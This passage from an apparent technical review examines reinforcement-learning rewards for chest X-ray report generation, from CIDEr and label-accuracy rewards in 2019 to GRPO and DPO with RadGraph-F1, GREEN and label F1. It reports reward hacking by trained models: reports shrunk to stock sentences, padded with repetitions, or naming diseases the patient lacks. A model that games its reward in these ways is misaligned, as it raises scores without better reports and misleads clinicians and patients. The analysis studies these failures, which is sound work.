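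loss = − E[ r(Z, Z*) − r(Zᵍ, Z*) ],

where r is the CIDEr-D score and E is the average over sampled reports. Suppose the sampled report scores 1.3 and the greedy one 1.1. The difference is +0.2, so the update makes every word of the sampled report more probable. If the sampled report had scored 0.9, the update would have made every word less probable. The whole report gets one score, so a correct mention of an effusion can lose probability because the sentences around it matched badly.

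The clinical reward uses the CheXpert labeller. For each category, it converts a report's label into a probability of disease: 1 for a positive mention, 0 for a negative mention or none, and 0.5 for an uncertain one. With p for the generated report and p* for the reference, the reward for that category is

p × p* + (1 − p)(1 − p*).

The clinical reward is the sum of the scores for each category, which are 1 when the reports agree, 0 when they disagree and 0.5 when either is uncertain. In the combined version, Liu and colleagues multiplied the clinical reward by ten to bring the two rewards to a similar scale.

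The 2019 experiment used 141,783 findings sections from an early release of MIMIC-CXR and 3,336 from IU X-ray, with a fifth of the patients in each dataset kept for testing.

### Better wording, hardly better labels

The table gives the scores from the original paper. Show and Tell is an older captioning network without attention. Noise-RNN is a recurrent language model that Liu and colleagues trained only on the reports, so it generates text without using the X-ray. "All findings denied" is a rule that assigns negative labels to every patient and produces no text.

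| Source of the report | MIMIC-CXR CIDEr | MIMIC-CXR ROUGE-L | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | IU X-ray CIDEr | IU X-ray ROUGE-L | IU X-ray accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All findings denied | – | – | 0.828 | – | – | 0.911 |
| Noise-RNN | 0.716 | 0.272 | 0.803 | 0.747 | 0.291 | 0.914 |
| Nearest-neighbour report | 0.755 | 0.244 | 0.818 | 0.728 | 0.201 | 0.911 |
| Show and Tell | 0.886 | 0.300 | 0.837 | 0.926 | 0.306 | 0.915 |
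| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.967 | 0.288 | 0.849 | 1.276 | 0.313 | 0.908 |
| TieNet (rebuilt) | 1.004 | 0.296 | 0.848 | 1.334 | 0.311 | 0.902 |
| CIDEr reward | 1.153 | 0.307 | 0.834 | 1.490 | 0.359 | 0.916 |
| Clinical reward | 0.956 | 0.284 | 0.868 | 0.707 | 0.244 | 0.917 |
| Both rewards | 1.046 | 0.306 | 0.867 | 1.424 | 0.354 | 0.918 |

The network trained with the CIDEr reward had the highest CIDEr, ROUGE-L and BLEU scores on both datasets. Its label accuracy on MIMIC-CXR was 0.834, compared with 0.828 for a rule that denies every finding. Liu and colleagues describe its accuracy as not significantly above the rule's. They report no statistical test, and a gap of 0.006 over 69,031 test cases amounts to about 5,800 labels, so they probably mean that the gap is small. On IU X-ray, which had about 670 test reports, the gap was 0.005 and could easily be chance. Three networks trained without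 reinforcement learning had higher accuracy on MIMIC-CXR despite lower word overlap, although one of them, TieNet, had also learned to classify the CheXpert labels directly.

The comparison may make the CIDEr reward look better than it is. The counts that Liu and colleagues list for the 14 categories add up to 137,480 positive labels, or 14.2% of all labels in the test set. Denying all 14 in every report should therefore be right 85.8% of the time, more often than the network's 83.4%. Liu and colleagues give 82.8% for this baseline, possibly because they treated uncertain mentions or the "No Finding" category differently. If 85.8% is the right baseline, only the two networks with a clinical reward beat it.

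The precision of the network with the CIDEr reward suggests that it did use the X-ray. If its reports were unrelated to the images, its precision for each finding would equal that finding's prevalence. Effusion occurs in 22% of the test cases, and the network was right in 49% of the cases where it reported one. For the ten categories it reported, precision was between 1.4 and 2.8 times the prevalence. Its overall accuracy stayed low because false alarms offset the gains from correctly reported findings. It also never reported an enlarged heart, which occurs in 28% of the test cases, or a fracture, a lung lesion or a pleural abnormality other than effusion.

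Noise-RNN's results show that ROUGE-L scores depend little on the image. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.272 on MIMIC-CXR, 89% of the best in the table, and within 0.02 of TieNet's on IU X-ray. It outscored the nearest-neighbour reports on this metric in both datasets. On IU X-ray it also beat the network trained with only the clinical reward on every word-overlap score, including BLEU-4 (0.061 against 0.036). CIDEr separates the networks better, but Noise-RNN still scored 0.716 on MIMIC-CXR, 62% of the best score, so about 0.7 is a more useful baseline than zero for CIDEr scores on that dataset.

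Liu and colleagues give no scores for their network before reinforcement learning, so their table doesn't show whether the CIDEr reward raised or lowered its label accuracy. In *Token Imbalance Adaptation for Radiology Report Generation*, Wu, Huang and Huang (2023) compared CMN, which learns only from next-word prediction, with CMM+RL, a similar network trained with added word-overlap rewards. On MIMIC-CXR, CMM+RL had a higher BLEU-1 (0.381 against 0.356) but a much lower F1 on CheXpert labels (0.284 against 0.412). On IU X-ray, its F1 was also lower (0.408 against 0.648). This is only weak evidence that a word-overlap reward can harm clinical content, because the two networks differ in more than the reward and some F1 values in the comparison are implausibly high, up to 0.944 for Wu and colleagues' own system.

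### When a denial earns the higher reward

A short calculation shows why such a reward favours normal wording. Let q be the probability, given the image, that the patient has a certain finding. The network can write a normal sentence, which earns on average a if the finding is absent and b if it is present. Or it can write an abnormal sentence, which earns c if the finding is present and d if it is absent. The expected rewards are

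normal sentence: (1 − q)a + qb,

abnormal sentence: qc + (1 − q)d.

The normal sentence has the higher expected reward when (1 − q)(a − d) > q(c − b). As long as a is larger than d and c is larger than b, this is the same as

q < (a − d) / ((a − d) + (c − b)).

With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.3, c = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78. For an X-ray with a 70% probability of effusion, the normal sentence has an average reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the abnormal one has an average reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44. A network trained to maximise this reward would therefore write the normal sentence even when it estimates a 70% probability of effusion.

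The threshold is above one half because c is smaller than a. Radiologists rule out an effusion in a few stock phrases, so a correct denial usually matches the reference word for word. When there is an effusion, they describe its side, its size, whether it has grown, and perhaps what lies next to it. The wording varies so much that a correct sentence may share only a few words with the reference. The value of b is well above zero because "no pleural effusion" and "small left pleural effusion" have two words in common.

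If c falls below b, the abnormal sentence scores lower at every value of q, even when the finding is certain. This happened with Pino and colleagues' three short texts from 2021, where the text that denied both findings scored far higher than the correct report that used different words.

The value d also matters. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reference reads "no pleural effusion", a word-overlap reward scores "mild pleural effusion" higher than an unrelated sentence or an empty text. The reward therefore gives some credit for naming a disease the patient does not have. This may be why their network with the CIDEr reward produced so many false positives instead of denying every finding.

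### How CIDEr changes the calculation

CIDEr gives little weight to phrases that occur in many reports. This lowers a, since a correct denial consists of such phrases, and raises the reward for an abnormal sentence that matches the reference. Both changes lower the threshold. But c is an average over matches and mismatches, and CIDEr does not make the wording match more often. It also increases the penalty for a mismatch. The score is a cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the generated report's vector, and rare words add a lot to that length. A rare phrase absent from the reference therefore lowers the credit for everything else in the report.

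Suppose a falls to 0.8 while b and d stay at 0.3. An abnormal sentence now scores 1 if its wording matches and 0.2 if not. For a finding that radiologists describe in standard terms, half of the correct sentences might match, so c = 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63. For a finding with more varied descriptions, perhaps a quarter match, so c = 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. At a probability of 70%, the network would report the first finding and deny the second. CIDEr thus helps the network report abnormalities that have their own stock phrases, but can make it less likely to report others.

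Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr for images with many reference descriptions. They collected 50 descriptions of each image and found that the metric's agreement with human judgement improved as they added references, most clearly over the first ten. Wording matters less with many references, because a correct but unusual phrase has a fair chance of matching one of them, but an X-ray has only one reference report.

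Vedantam and colleagues also expected developers to optimise for their metric, and warned that this could produce sentences that score well but that people would judge to be poor. They designed CIDEr-D to prevent this. It limits the credit for repeated phrases and multiplies the score by exp(−Δ²/72), where Δ is the difference in length between the two texts. This factor is 0.61 for a difference of six words and 0.14 for twelve. They tuned it on captions of about ten words, whereas MIMIC-CXR reports average about 60 by Wu and colleagues' count. A network generates its report without access to the length of the radiologist's, so a report of typical length is the safest choice. An extra sentence about an abnormality can lower the score even when it is correct.

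The calculation treats each finding as a separate choice and assumes that training finds the best policy. Neither is true of real training, and the 2019 results only partly match the calculation. The reports never mentioned enlarged hearts, although the CIDEr version of the argument would suggest that they should, since the finding has a standard name, "cardiomegaly".

### The same pull in next-word training

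Networks trained only to predict the next word also tend to produce normal text, because abnormal findings can be worded in more ways than normal ones. If 70% of similar X-rays show an effusion, the training loss is lowest when the network gives the abnormal sentences a total probability of 70%. If that 70% is spread evenly over five ways of describing the effusion, each has 14%, while a normal statement with only one form has 30%. A search for the single most probable sentence then returns the normal one. Liu and colleagues used beam search, keeping the four most probable partial sentences at each step, but this does not remove the problem.

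Training data also contain far more examples of common wording. In both datasets, Wu and colleagues found that the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary accounts for over 82% of all words, while over 80% of the disease-related terms lie outside it. In IU X-ray, the frequent medical words include "pleural", "effusion" and "focal", which also appear in normal sentences, and the rare ones include "hemorrhage" and "prosthesis". Yan, He and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, blame uninformative sentences on the dominance of normal findings. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, give a similar explanation for large multimodal models, which they say overlook findings such as tumours and fractures. One remedy is to change the loss. *Med3D-R1*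 (2026), a model for CT scans, multiplies the loss on every word of an abnormal sentence by a factor greater than one.

Reinforcement learning starts from a network trained to predict the next word, so it begins with this tendency and can amplify it. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) explain in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* that the training can only reward wording that the network samples. If the network gives a rare word a tiny probability, the word is almost never sampled and so almost never rewarded, however well it would have scored. Common words are sampled constantly, and those that receive a good reward become even more probable.

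Honda and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs. The number of different words in one network's captions fell from 878 after next-word training alone to 577 after reinforcement learning, even though its CIDEr rose from 1.092 to 1.227. Another network gave four different photographs the same caption. Nobody has published a vocabulary count for Liu and colleagues' reports, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject of the images. It adds a second obstacle to the one in the calculation, because the network may never generate an abnormal sentence even where one would score higher.

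Word-overlap rewards are still in use. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a large vision-language model on MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray with BLEU-4 as the reward. They chose BLEU-4 because its values varied little and tended to move in the same direction as the clinical metrics. On MIMIC-CXR, their system beat the best earlier method by 5.1% in BLEU-4 and by 4.5% in CheXpert F1, which reached 0.506. A system trained with a word-overlap reward can therefore still get good clinical scores.

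Two features of the method probably helped. During fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues gave the model a disease classifier's predictions. When a network can tell most sick patients from healthy ones, q is usually near 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.78 changes few decisions. They also periodically reset the model to its best version so far, which they selected with a score that included RadGraph-F1. A clinical metric therefore influenced training without being part of the reward.

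### What the clinical reward added

With both rewards, Liu and colleagues' network kept nearly all of its word overlap on MIMIC-CXR. BLEU-4 was 0.103 instead of 0.104, and CIDEr fell by 9%. Accuracy rose from 0.834 to 0.867, although a single fixed report later matched that figure in Babar and colleagues' experiment. The clinical reward alone did as well on accuracy but damaged the text, most of all on IU X-ray, where BLEU-1 dropped to 0.162, and adding the CIDEr reward prevented this. Accuracy on IU X-ray stayed between 0.916 and 0.918 whichever reward was used. Only 5.4% of disease annotations in IU X-ray are positive, compared with 16.7% in MIMIC-CXR, so the network had few positive cases to learn from.

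Precision and recall show where the gain on MIMIC-CXR came from. The first two columns below give Liu and colleagues' figures for each, pooled over all 14 categories. The other two, calculated from these, are micro F1 and the number of positive labels in the generated reports as a percentage of the number in the references.

| Source of the report | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Positive labels |
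|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour report | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 104% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.430 | 0.367 | 0.396 | 85% |
| TieNet (rebuilt) | 0.473 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 75% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.387 | 86% |
| Clinical reward | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 36% |
| Both rewards | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.338 | 40% |

The clinical reward cut the network's positive statements by more than half. A larger share of those it made were correct, but it missed over three quarters of the positive labels. By micro F1, both networks with a clinical reward scored lower than the one trained on CIDEr alone and lower than copying the report of a similar patient, although ranking by accuracy reverses the order.

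The threshold formula explains this as well. Under the clinical reward, a correct statement earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 whether the finding is present or absent, so a = c = 1, b = d = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Varied wording no longer counts against an abnormal sentence as long as the labeller recognises it, and a network that estimates a 70% chance of effusion should now report it. But 50% is still hard to reach for rare findings. Fractures occur in 3.8% of the test cases. To raise that probability to 50%, the signs on the X-ray must be about 25 times as common in patients with a fracture as in patients without one, compared with about 89 times for the earlier threshold of 0.78. None of the six trained networks in the paper ever reported a fracture, and the network with both rewards also never reported oedema, consolidation, a lung lesion or a pleural abnormality other than effusion.

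Liu and colleagues attribute the poor recall to their reward, which optimises accuracy. For screening, they suggest using recall at a fixed precision, or an F score that gives recall more weight, as the reward. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, where adding only a clinical reward raised precision from 0.392 to 0.590 but left recall at about 0.33.

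A co-author who had practised as a clinician read a sample of the 2019 reports. The network with both rewards tended to be right about effusions, collapsed lung tissue and enlarged hearts. In one case the radiologist had described a moderately enlarged heart, mild collapse at both lung bases and healed rib fractures. The network reported only a mildly enlarged heart, and TieNet reported nothing abnormal. The network also tended to mention breathing tubes, had trouble identifying particular lines such as chest tubes, and was unreliable on lung lesions. The co-author could not say whether its reports were better than TieNet's, and found that neither system described most findings well, especially in abnormal cases. The sample was small and the reader was not independent, but the network's 0.019 gain in accuracy over TieNet was too small, or of the wrong kind, for a clinician to notice.

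## Training for clinical scores: rewards tested in 2025 and 2026

The clinical reward that Liu and colleagues used in 2019 made their network more precise, but the network then missed over three quarters of the positive labels. Developers have since trained larger models with rewards based on other clinical scores, including RadGraph-F1, GREEN and label F1. Most of these rewards increased the number of diseases that reports name correctly. Several also led models to raise their scores in new ways without improving the reports, such as by writing very short reports, repeating sentences or naming diseases that the patient does not have.

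### Learning from a group of reports

Most of the newer experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps. For each X-ray, the model writes a group of G reports, drawing each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. A metric compares every report with the reference and gives it a reward R. Each report then gets an advantage,

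Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁ … R_G)) / std(R₁ … R_G),

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes the words of reports with a positive advantage more probable and the words of the others less probable. A cap limits how far one update can change a word's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The main difference from the 2019 method is the comparison: Liu and colleagues compared each sampled report with the network's own greedy report, while GRPO compares it with the group's average.

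Suppose four reports earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lets a tiny difference in reward affect training as much as a large one. If the reports in a group differ only in length or phrasing, the model learns whichever length or phrasing scores higher.

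When all the reports in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that X-ray. Lu and colleagues found that this happened in 35.5% of groups when they used all their training data. Training also cannot make the model more likely to mention a finding that none of the sampled reports mentions. If the model mentions a finding in 5% of its reports for an X-ray, about a third of groups of eight will include a mention. At 1%, about 8% of groups will. GRPO therefore has the same limitation that Honda and colleagues described for ordinary photographs, where training could reward only wording that the network already produced.

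### Four rewards for the same model

Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards on the same starting model. They used RadVLM, a model with eight billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on over a million pairs of chest X-rays and texts, and trained it with GRPO once with each reward, using eight reports per X-ray. The rewards were RadCliQ (with its sign reversed, since lower is better), BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and GLEU. GLEU is a variant of BLEU that takes the lower of precision and recall on short phrases, so both padding and omission reduce it.

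The test reports came from MIMIC-CXR, without their references to earlier examinations. All scores except RadCliQ are multiplied by 100.

| Reward | Characters per report | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RadVLM) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 53.3 | 26.0 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 59.2 | 29.9 |
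| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 61.6 | 29.0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 48.8 | 22.8 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 59.2 | 29.8 |

The RadCliQ, BERTScore and GLEU rewards improved all seven metrics. The RadGraph-F1 reward improved only RadGraph-F1, by 1.1 points, and cut the average report to 93 characters, about three short stock sentences. Gundersen and colleagues call this strong evidence of reward hacking, or raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The model trained on RadCliQ had a higher RadGraph-F1 than the model trained on RadGraph-F1, possibly because the reward used the "complete" variant of RadGraph-F1 while the table shows the "partial" variant.

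The formula for F1 suggests which statements such a reward removes. F1 is 2M/(G + R), where M is the number of matched elements, G the number in the generated report and R the number in the reference. Adding an element raises the expected score when its chance of a match is more than roughly half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.2 that chance must exceed 10%. "No pneumothorax" easily exceeds this threshold. A description of an opacity consists of several elements, such as the opacity, the lobe and the side, and some may fall below it. The reward thus gives unearned credit to brief reports that contain only the safest statements.

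Gundersen and colleagues do not print any of the short reports, but the label scores indicate that not all of them were normal. At the usual MIMIC-CXR label frequencies, a fixed normal report would score about 24 in micro F1 and about 4 in macro F1, well below the 34.1 and 18.4 in the table. Still, micro F1 fell by 30% and macro F1 by 40%, so the loss was probably greater for the less common findings.

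RadCliQ includes RadGraph-F1 but did not lead to such short reports, probably because it also includes the similarity of disease labels, which falls when a report leaves out a disease. RadCliQ can still reward conventional wording and shared normal statements because its other components do.

As rewards, BERTScore and GLEU, which measure wording and are not specific to medicine, produced a higher macro F1 than RadCliQ. This seems to contradict the 2019 experiment, where a word-overlap reward hardly improved the labels. The starting model probably explains the difference, as with Guo and colleagues' BLEU-4 reward, because RadVLM could already distinguish many sick patients from healthy ones. Gundersen and colleagues caution that longer answers may partly explain the higher GREEN scores under these two rewards. Length could explain the small lead over the RadCliQ version, but not the gain over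 the original RadVLM, whose reports were just as long.

The comparison has no separate results for rare findings, but the gap between micro and macro F1 gives some indication of how the models handle them. RadVLM trained on RadCliQ had a micro F1 of 57.0, compared with 54.5 for CheXagent-2 and 53.3 for LLaVA-Rad, two other chest X-ray models. Its macro F1 was 33.4, well below 38.7 for CheXagent-2 and 39.2 for LLaVA-Rad.

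The gap was clearer when Gundersen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model underlying RadVLM, with the RadCliQ reward but without first fine-tuning it on X-rays. BERTScore rose from 42.0 to 55.8 and micro F1 from 35.3 to 47.4, while macro F1 rose only from 20.4 to 22.3. The model learned the wording of reports and the common findings, but very little about less common findings.

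### Repeated sentences and counted errors

GREEN seems better suited to be a reward because it counts significant errors. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it as an automatic judge in place of human feedback. Unlike GRPO, their method collected all the judgements before training. CheXagent, an eight-billion-parameter model, wrote four reports for each of 80,000 MIMIC-CXR examples. Hein and colleagues scored the reports with GREEN and kept the best, y_c, and the worst, y_r, as a pair.

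They then compared several training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = − log σ( β log[π(y_c)/π₀(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π₀(y_r)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a report, π₀ is the probability from the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the chosen report becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

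The chosen reports were on average only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, but in the DPO version with the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, exactly or in slightly different words. The other four training methods also lengthened the reports, to between 63 and 112 words.

GREEN's formula probably explains this. A report with three matched findings and three significant errors scores 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. If the report repeats its three correct statements and the language model counts them again, the score rises to 6/(6 + 3) = 0.67. Adding one new correct statement to the original report, such as "no pneumothorax", would raise the score to 4/(4 + 3) = 0.57. Long reports can therefore score higher without correcting any errors, either by restating correct findings or by adding normal ones that are almost certain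 to match.

To correct for length, Hein and colleagues divide GREEN by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's whenever the report is longer, so a report twice as long as the reference keeps half its score. They used this length-controlled score only to choose among training settings, not to make new pairs, and the selected DPO version wrote 68.7 words on average. The correction also lowers the score of a long report whose additional findings are real, and it does nothing about reports that are too short.

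The newer CheXagent-2 showed no clear sign of the problem. Its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the radiologists' average of 58.4. Training with the same metric can therefore cause repetition in one model while bringing another's reports closer to a normal length.

Hein and colleagues also used BERTScore as the judge and scored the disease labels with CheXbert. The table gives the DPO results, with F1 multiplied by 100.

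| Model | Judge | Macro F1, 14 categories | Micro F1, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None | 38.9 | 50.9 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 42.5 | 56.1 |
| CheXagent-2 | None | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 45.8 | 59.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 43.0 | 59.7 |

Training CheXagent with GREEN as the judge raised its GREEN score by 31% but its macro F1 by only 7%, so much of the gain did not carry over to disease labels. Training with BERTScore produced better labels than training with GREEN, which Hein and colleagues did not expect and tentatively attribute to the length problem. For CheXagent-2, both judges raised micro F1 by the same amount, but macro F1 fell by 1.6 points with BERTScore. The fall is not statistically significant, but it fits the pattern expected from a reward for common wording, in which the common findings improve and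 the average over all findings does not. Hein and colleagues also list scores for each of the 14 categories, but their main comparison relies on these averages.

A developer can also reward low error counts directly. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained UniRG-CXR in two stages. They first used GRPO with a weighted sum of BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph-F1 as the reward. They then added a reward of 1/(errors + 1), using a language model to count the clinical errors, and penalised the model for moving far from its first-stage version.

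Using a language model's judgement as the reward instead of this recipe lowered the inverse of RadCliQ from 1.23 to 0.77 (higher is better). Removing only the penalty lowered the score by 2.4%. These comparisons are biased towards the full recipe because its first stage optimises the components of RadCliQ.

Four radiologists provided a more independent test on the CheXpert Plus dataset. UniRG-CXR averaged 0.292 significant false findings and 0.875 significant omissions per report, while GPT-5, a general-purpose model, averaged 0.492 and 0.975. UniRG-CXR had 41% fewer false findings than GPT-5 but only 10% fewer omissions, and its omissions were three times as common as its false findings.

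The error-count reward may contribute to this imbalance. Leaving out an effusion that is present counts as one error. Reporting an effusion avoids that error only if the patient has one, and the report can still lose credit for the wrong side or size. A cautious report that leaves out doubtful findings can therefore earn a higher reward than it should. The comparison with GPT-5 can't establish the cause, because the two systems differ in much more than their reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report F1 by disease and describe their system as best on all the prevalent ones, but the radiologists' error counts do not separate rare findings from common ones.

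### Extra weight for diagnostic words

In ordinary GRPO, all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a report share one advantage. Lu and colleagues argue that this suits radiology poorly because most of a report's tokens belong to a template. Phrases such as "the heart size is" recur across patients and are needed for grammar, but they convey little about the diagnosis. Words such as "opacity" and "effusion", which do convey the diagnosis, make up a small part of the text. Lu and colleagues give no count, but the sentence statistics for both main datasets support the general point.

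Their method, DiTPO, multiplies the report's advantage by a separate weight for each token. They tested two ways to set the weights. One uses TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one report and rare in the others in its group. This gives a high weight to a disease that only one of the eight reports mentions, but also to an unusual way of calling the heart normal, a weakness it shares with CIDEr.

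The other method runs CheXbert on the generated report and calculates how much a small change in each token would alter CheXbert's scores for the diseases in the reference report. Tokens with a strong effect get a weight above 1.

To check the weights, Lu and colleagues hid the 10% of tokens with the highest weights in 10,000 sampled reports and measured how often the diagnostic labels changed. The rate was 32.7% for the CheXbert weights, 25.6% for TF-IDF and 16.4% for randomly chosen tokens. The test favours the CheXbert weights, because the labels depend on the same program that chose the tokens.

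A high weight enlarges a word's advantage, positive or negative, whether or not the word is correct. Suppose a report correctly mentions an effusion but invents two other diseases, and its advantage is −1. If "effusion" has a weight of 2, the word's advantage becomes −2, so training reduces the probability of the correct word more than that of the stock phrases around it. Over many groups, reports that mention real diseases should score above average more often than not, but the weighting cannot correct individual cases like this one.

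The reward is the F1 between the CheXbert labels of the generated and reference reports. In a second phase, Lu and colleagues add a quarter of the BLEU-2 score to improve the wording. They also train a version called DEER on a fifth of the data, favouring X-rays for which the model's reports give different diagnoses. In the MIMIC-CXR results below, "supervised" means that the model was trained only to predict the next word.

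| Training | Share of data in reinforcement learning | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 100% | 0.503 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.074 |
| DiTPO, TF-IDF weights | 100% | 0.525 | 0.559 | 0.511 | 0.124 |
| DiTPO, CheXbert weights | 100% | 0.519 | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.125 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 20% | 0.520 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.089 |
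| DEER, CheXbert weights | 20% | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Nearly all the gain in F1 came from reinforcement learning with the F1 reward, which raised it from 0.385 to 0.507. The CheXbert weights added 0.009, but Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so that difference could be due to chance. The weights had a larger effect on BLEU-4, which is odd for a method designed to draw attention away from stock phrases.

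Recall rose far more than precision, which did not happen under the 2019 clinical reward. By the same rule as for RadGraph-F1, when F1 is 0.5, reporting a disease raises the expected score if its probability is above about 25%. Under label accuracy, the threshold is 50%. A model that optimizes for this reward should therefore report more doubtful findings and raise more false alarms.

With F1 as the only reward, DEER reached an F1 of 0.514 but a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Adding BLEU-2 to the reward from the start gave an F1 of 0.510 and a BLEU-4 of 0.081, while adding it in the second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097. The label reward can therefore move a model away from the usual wording, but the added text may still be wrong, because a report that puts a disease on the wrong side still gets full credit. DEER and the full-data version of DiTPO have the same F1 of 0.516, but DEER scores 17% lower on GREEN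 and 20% lower on RadGraph-F1, two metrics that measure more than the labels.

DEER's choice of training data may also underrepresent rare findings. Lu and colleagues rank X-rays by how much the labels vary across ten generated reports, without using the reference report. An X-ray with a fracture that all ten reports miss therefore ranks as low as a normal X-ray that all ten describe correctly. Some of these X-rays are still selected, because a low rank only makes selection less likely.

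Lu and colleagues cite overlooked tumours and fractures as a reason for their work but report no separate score for either. Their MIMIC-CXR results use an F1 calculated for each report, which does not give rare findings equal weight. On CheXpert Plus, they do report a macro F1 of 0.355, compared with 0.336 for the best earlier system.

### Naming too many diseases

OraPO, a 2026 method, goes much further towards high recall. It combines GRPO with a DPO term, which gets more weight when all the sampled reports for an X-ray receive zero reward and so give GRPO no learning signal. The reward breaks a report into short factual statements, infers disease labels from them and compares these with the reference labels. *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, by Chen, Yu and colleagues, reports a micro recall of 0.811 on MIMIC-CXR after training on only 1,000 reports. Among the earlier systems in its table,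 EKAGen had the highest recall, at 0.483.

OraPO's micro F1 was 0.481 and its precision 0.342, so about two in three of the diseases it named were not in the reference. For every 100 positive labels in the references, the figures imply the following counts:

| System | Correctly reported | Missed | Reported without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKAGen | 48 | 52 | 45 |
| OraPO | 81 | 19 | 156 |

OraPO finds 33 more of the true labels but also adds 111 more false ones, more than three for each additional correct finding. It still does much better than naming every disease for every patient, which would give an F1 of only 0.25 if 14% of labels were positive, as in the 2019 test set.

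Chen, Yu and colleagues say this balance is deliberate and argue that missing a common disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. This is reasonable if a radiologist checks every draft and can quickly delete errors. It is less convincing if the report goes directly to the treating doctor, who might order a scan or treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. Even a radiologist may start to skim past warnings if most are false.

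Their own examples, from CheXpert Plus, show errors that the reward misses. In one, the radiologist ruled out pleural effusion and described a large consolidation in the right middle lobe, but the generated report describes effusions and pneumonia on both sides. It gets credit for pneumonia because the label does not include a location. In another, the radiologist described a possible small effusion and no change on a follow-up X-ray. The generated report says the effusion has grown, which still counts as a correct effusion. It also gives a heart measurement of 55 to 57 mm that does not appear in the reference.

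Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute the low ROUGE-L of these reports (0.102 to 0.164) mainly to differences in phrasing. Phrasing accounts for some of it, but these examples also contain clinical errors that neither the labels nor ROUGE-L would detect. Here, reports that mention many diseases get unearned credit, because a vague or partly wrong mention is enough for a label. The main OraPO results are macro averages, but the recall of 0.811 is a micro average, which rare findings affect very little.

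### Choosing the balance openly

The right number of false alarms depends on how a hospital uses the reports. Screening calls for few missed findings, while confirming a diagnosis calls for few false ones. In the system of Chen, Jin and colleagues, the user sets this balance with a number λ between 0 and 1. The clinical part of the reward is

λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall.

It makes up 90% of the total reward, and BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L make up the rest. During training, λ takes a random value for each example, and the decoder receives the same value as an input. The trained model can then write a more cautious or more inclusive report for the same X-ray without further training. As λ rose in steps from 0 to 1, precision increased and recall fell, and F1 was highest at λ = 0.3.

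At that setting, precision was 0.505, recall 0.656 and F1 0.571. For every 100 positive labels in the references, there were about 66 correct positives and 64 false ones, a far smaller excess than OraPO's. Recall was 0.330 with the clinical reward alone and rose to 0.656 only when Chen, Jin and colleagues also compared each report with a group of five, as GRPO does. Group comparison alone gave an F1 of 0.459, higher than the 0.423 for the clinical reward alone. Some of the improvement that papers credit to a clinical reward may therefore come from the newer training method.

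When λ is 0, the clinical reward measures only recall, so a report that names every disease earns full marks. A report can also earn full marks when λ is 1 by naming only the most likely disease. The advantage of this design is that the user can see whether errors tend toward naming too many diseases or too few.

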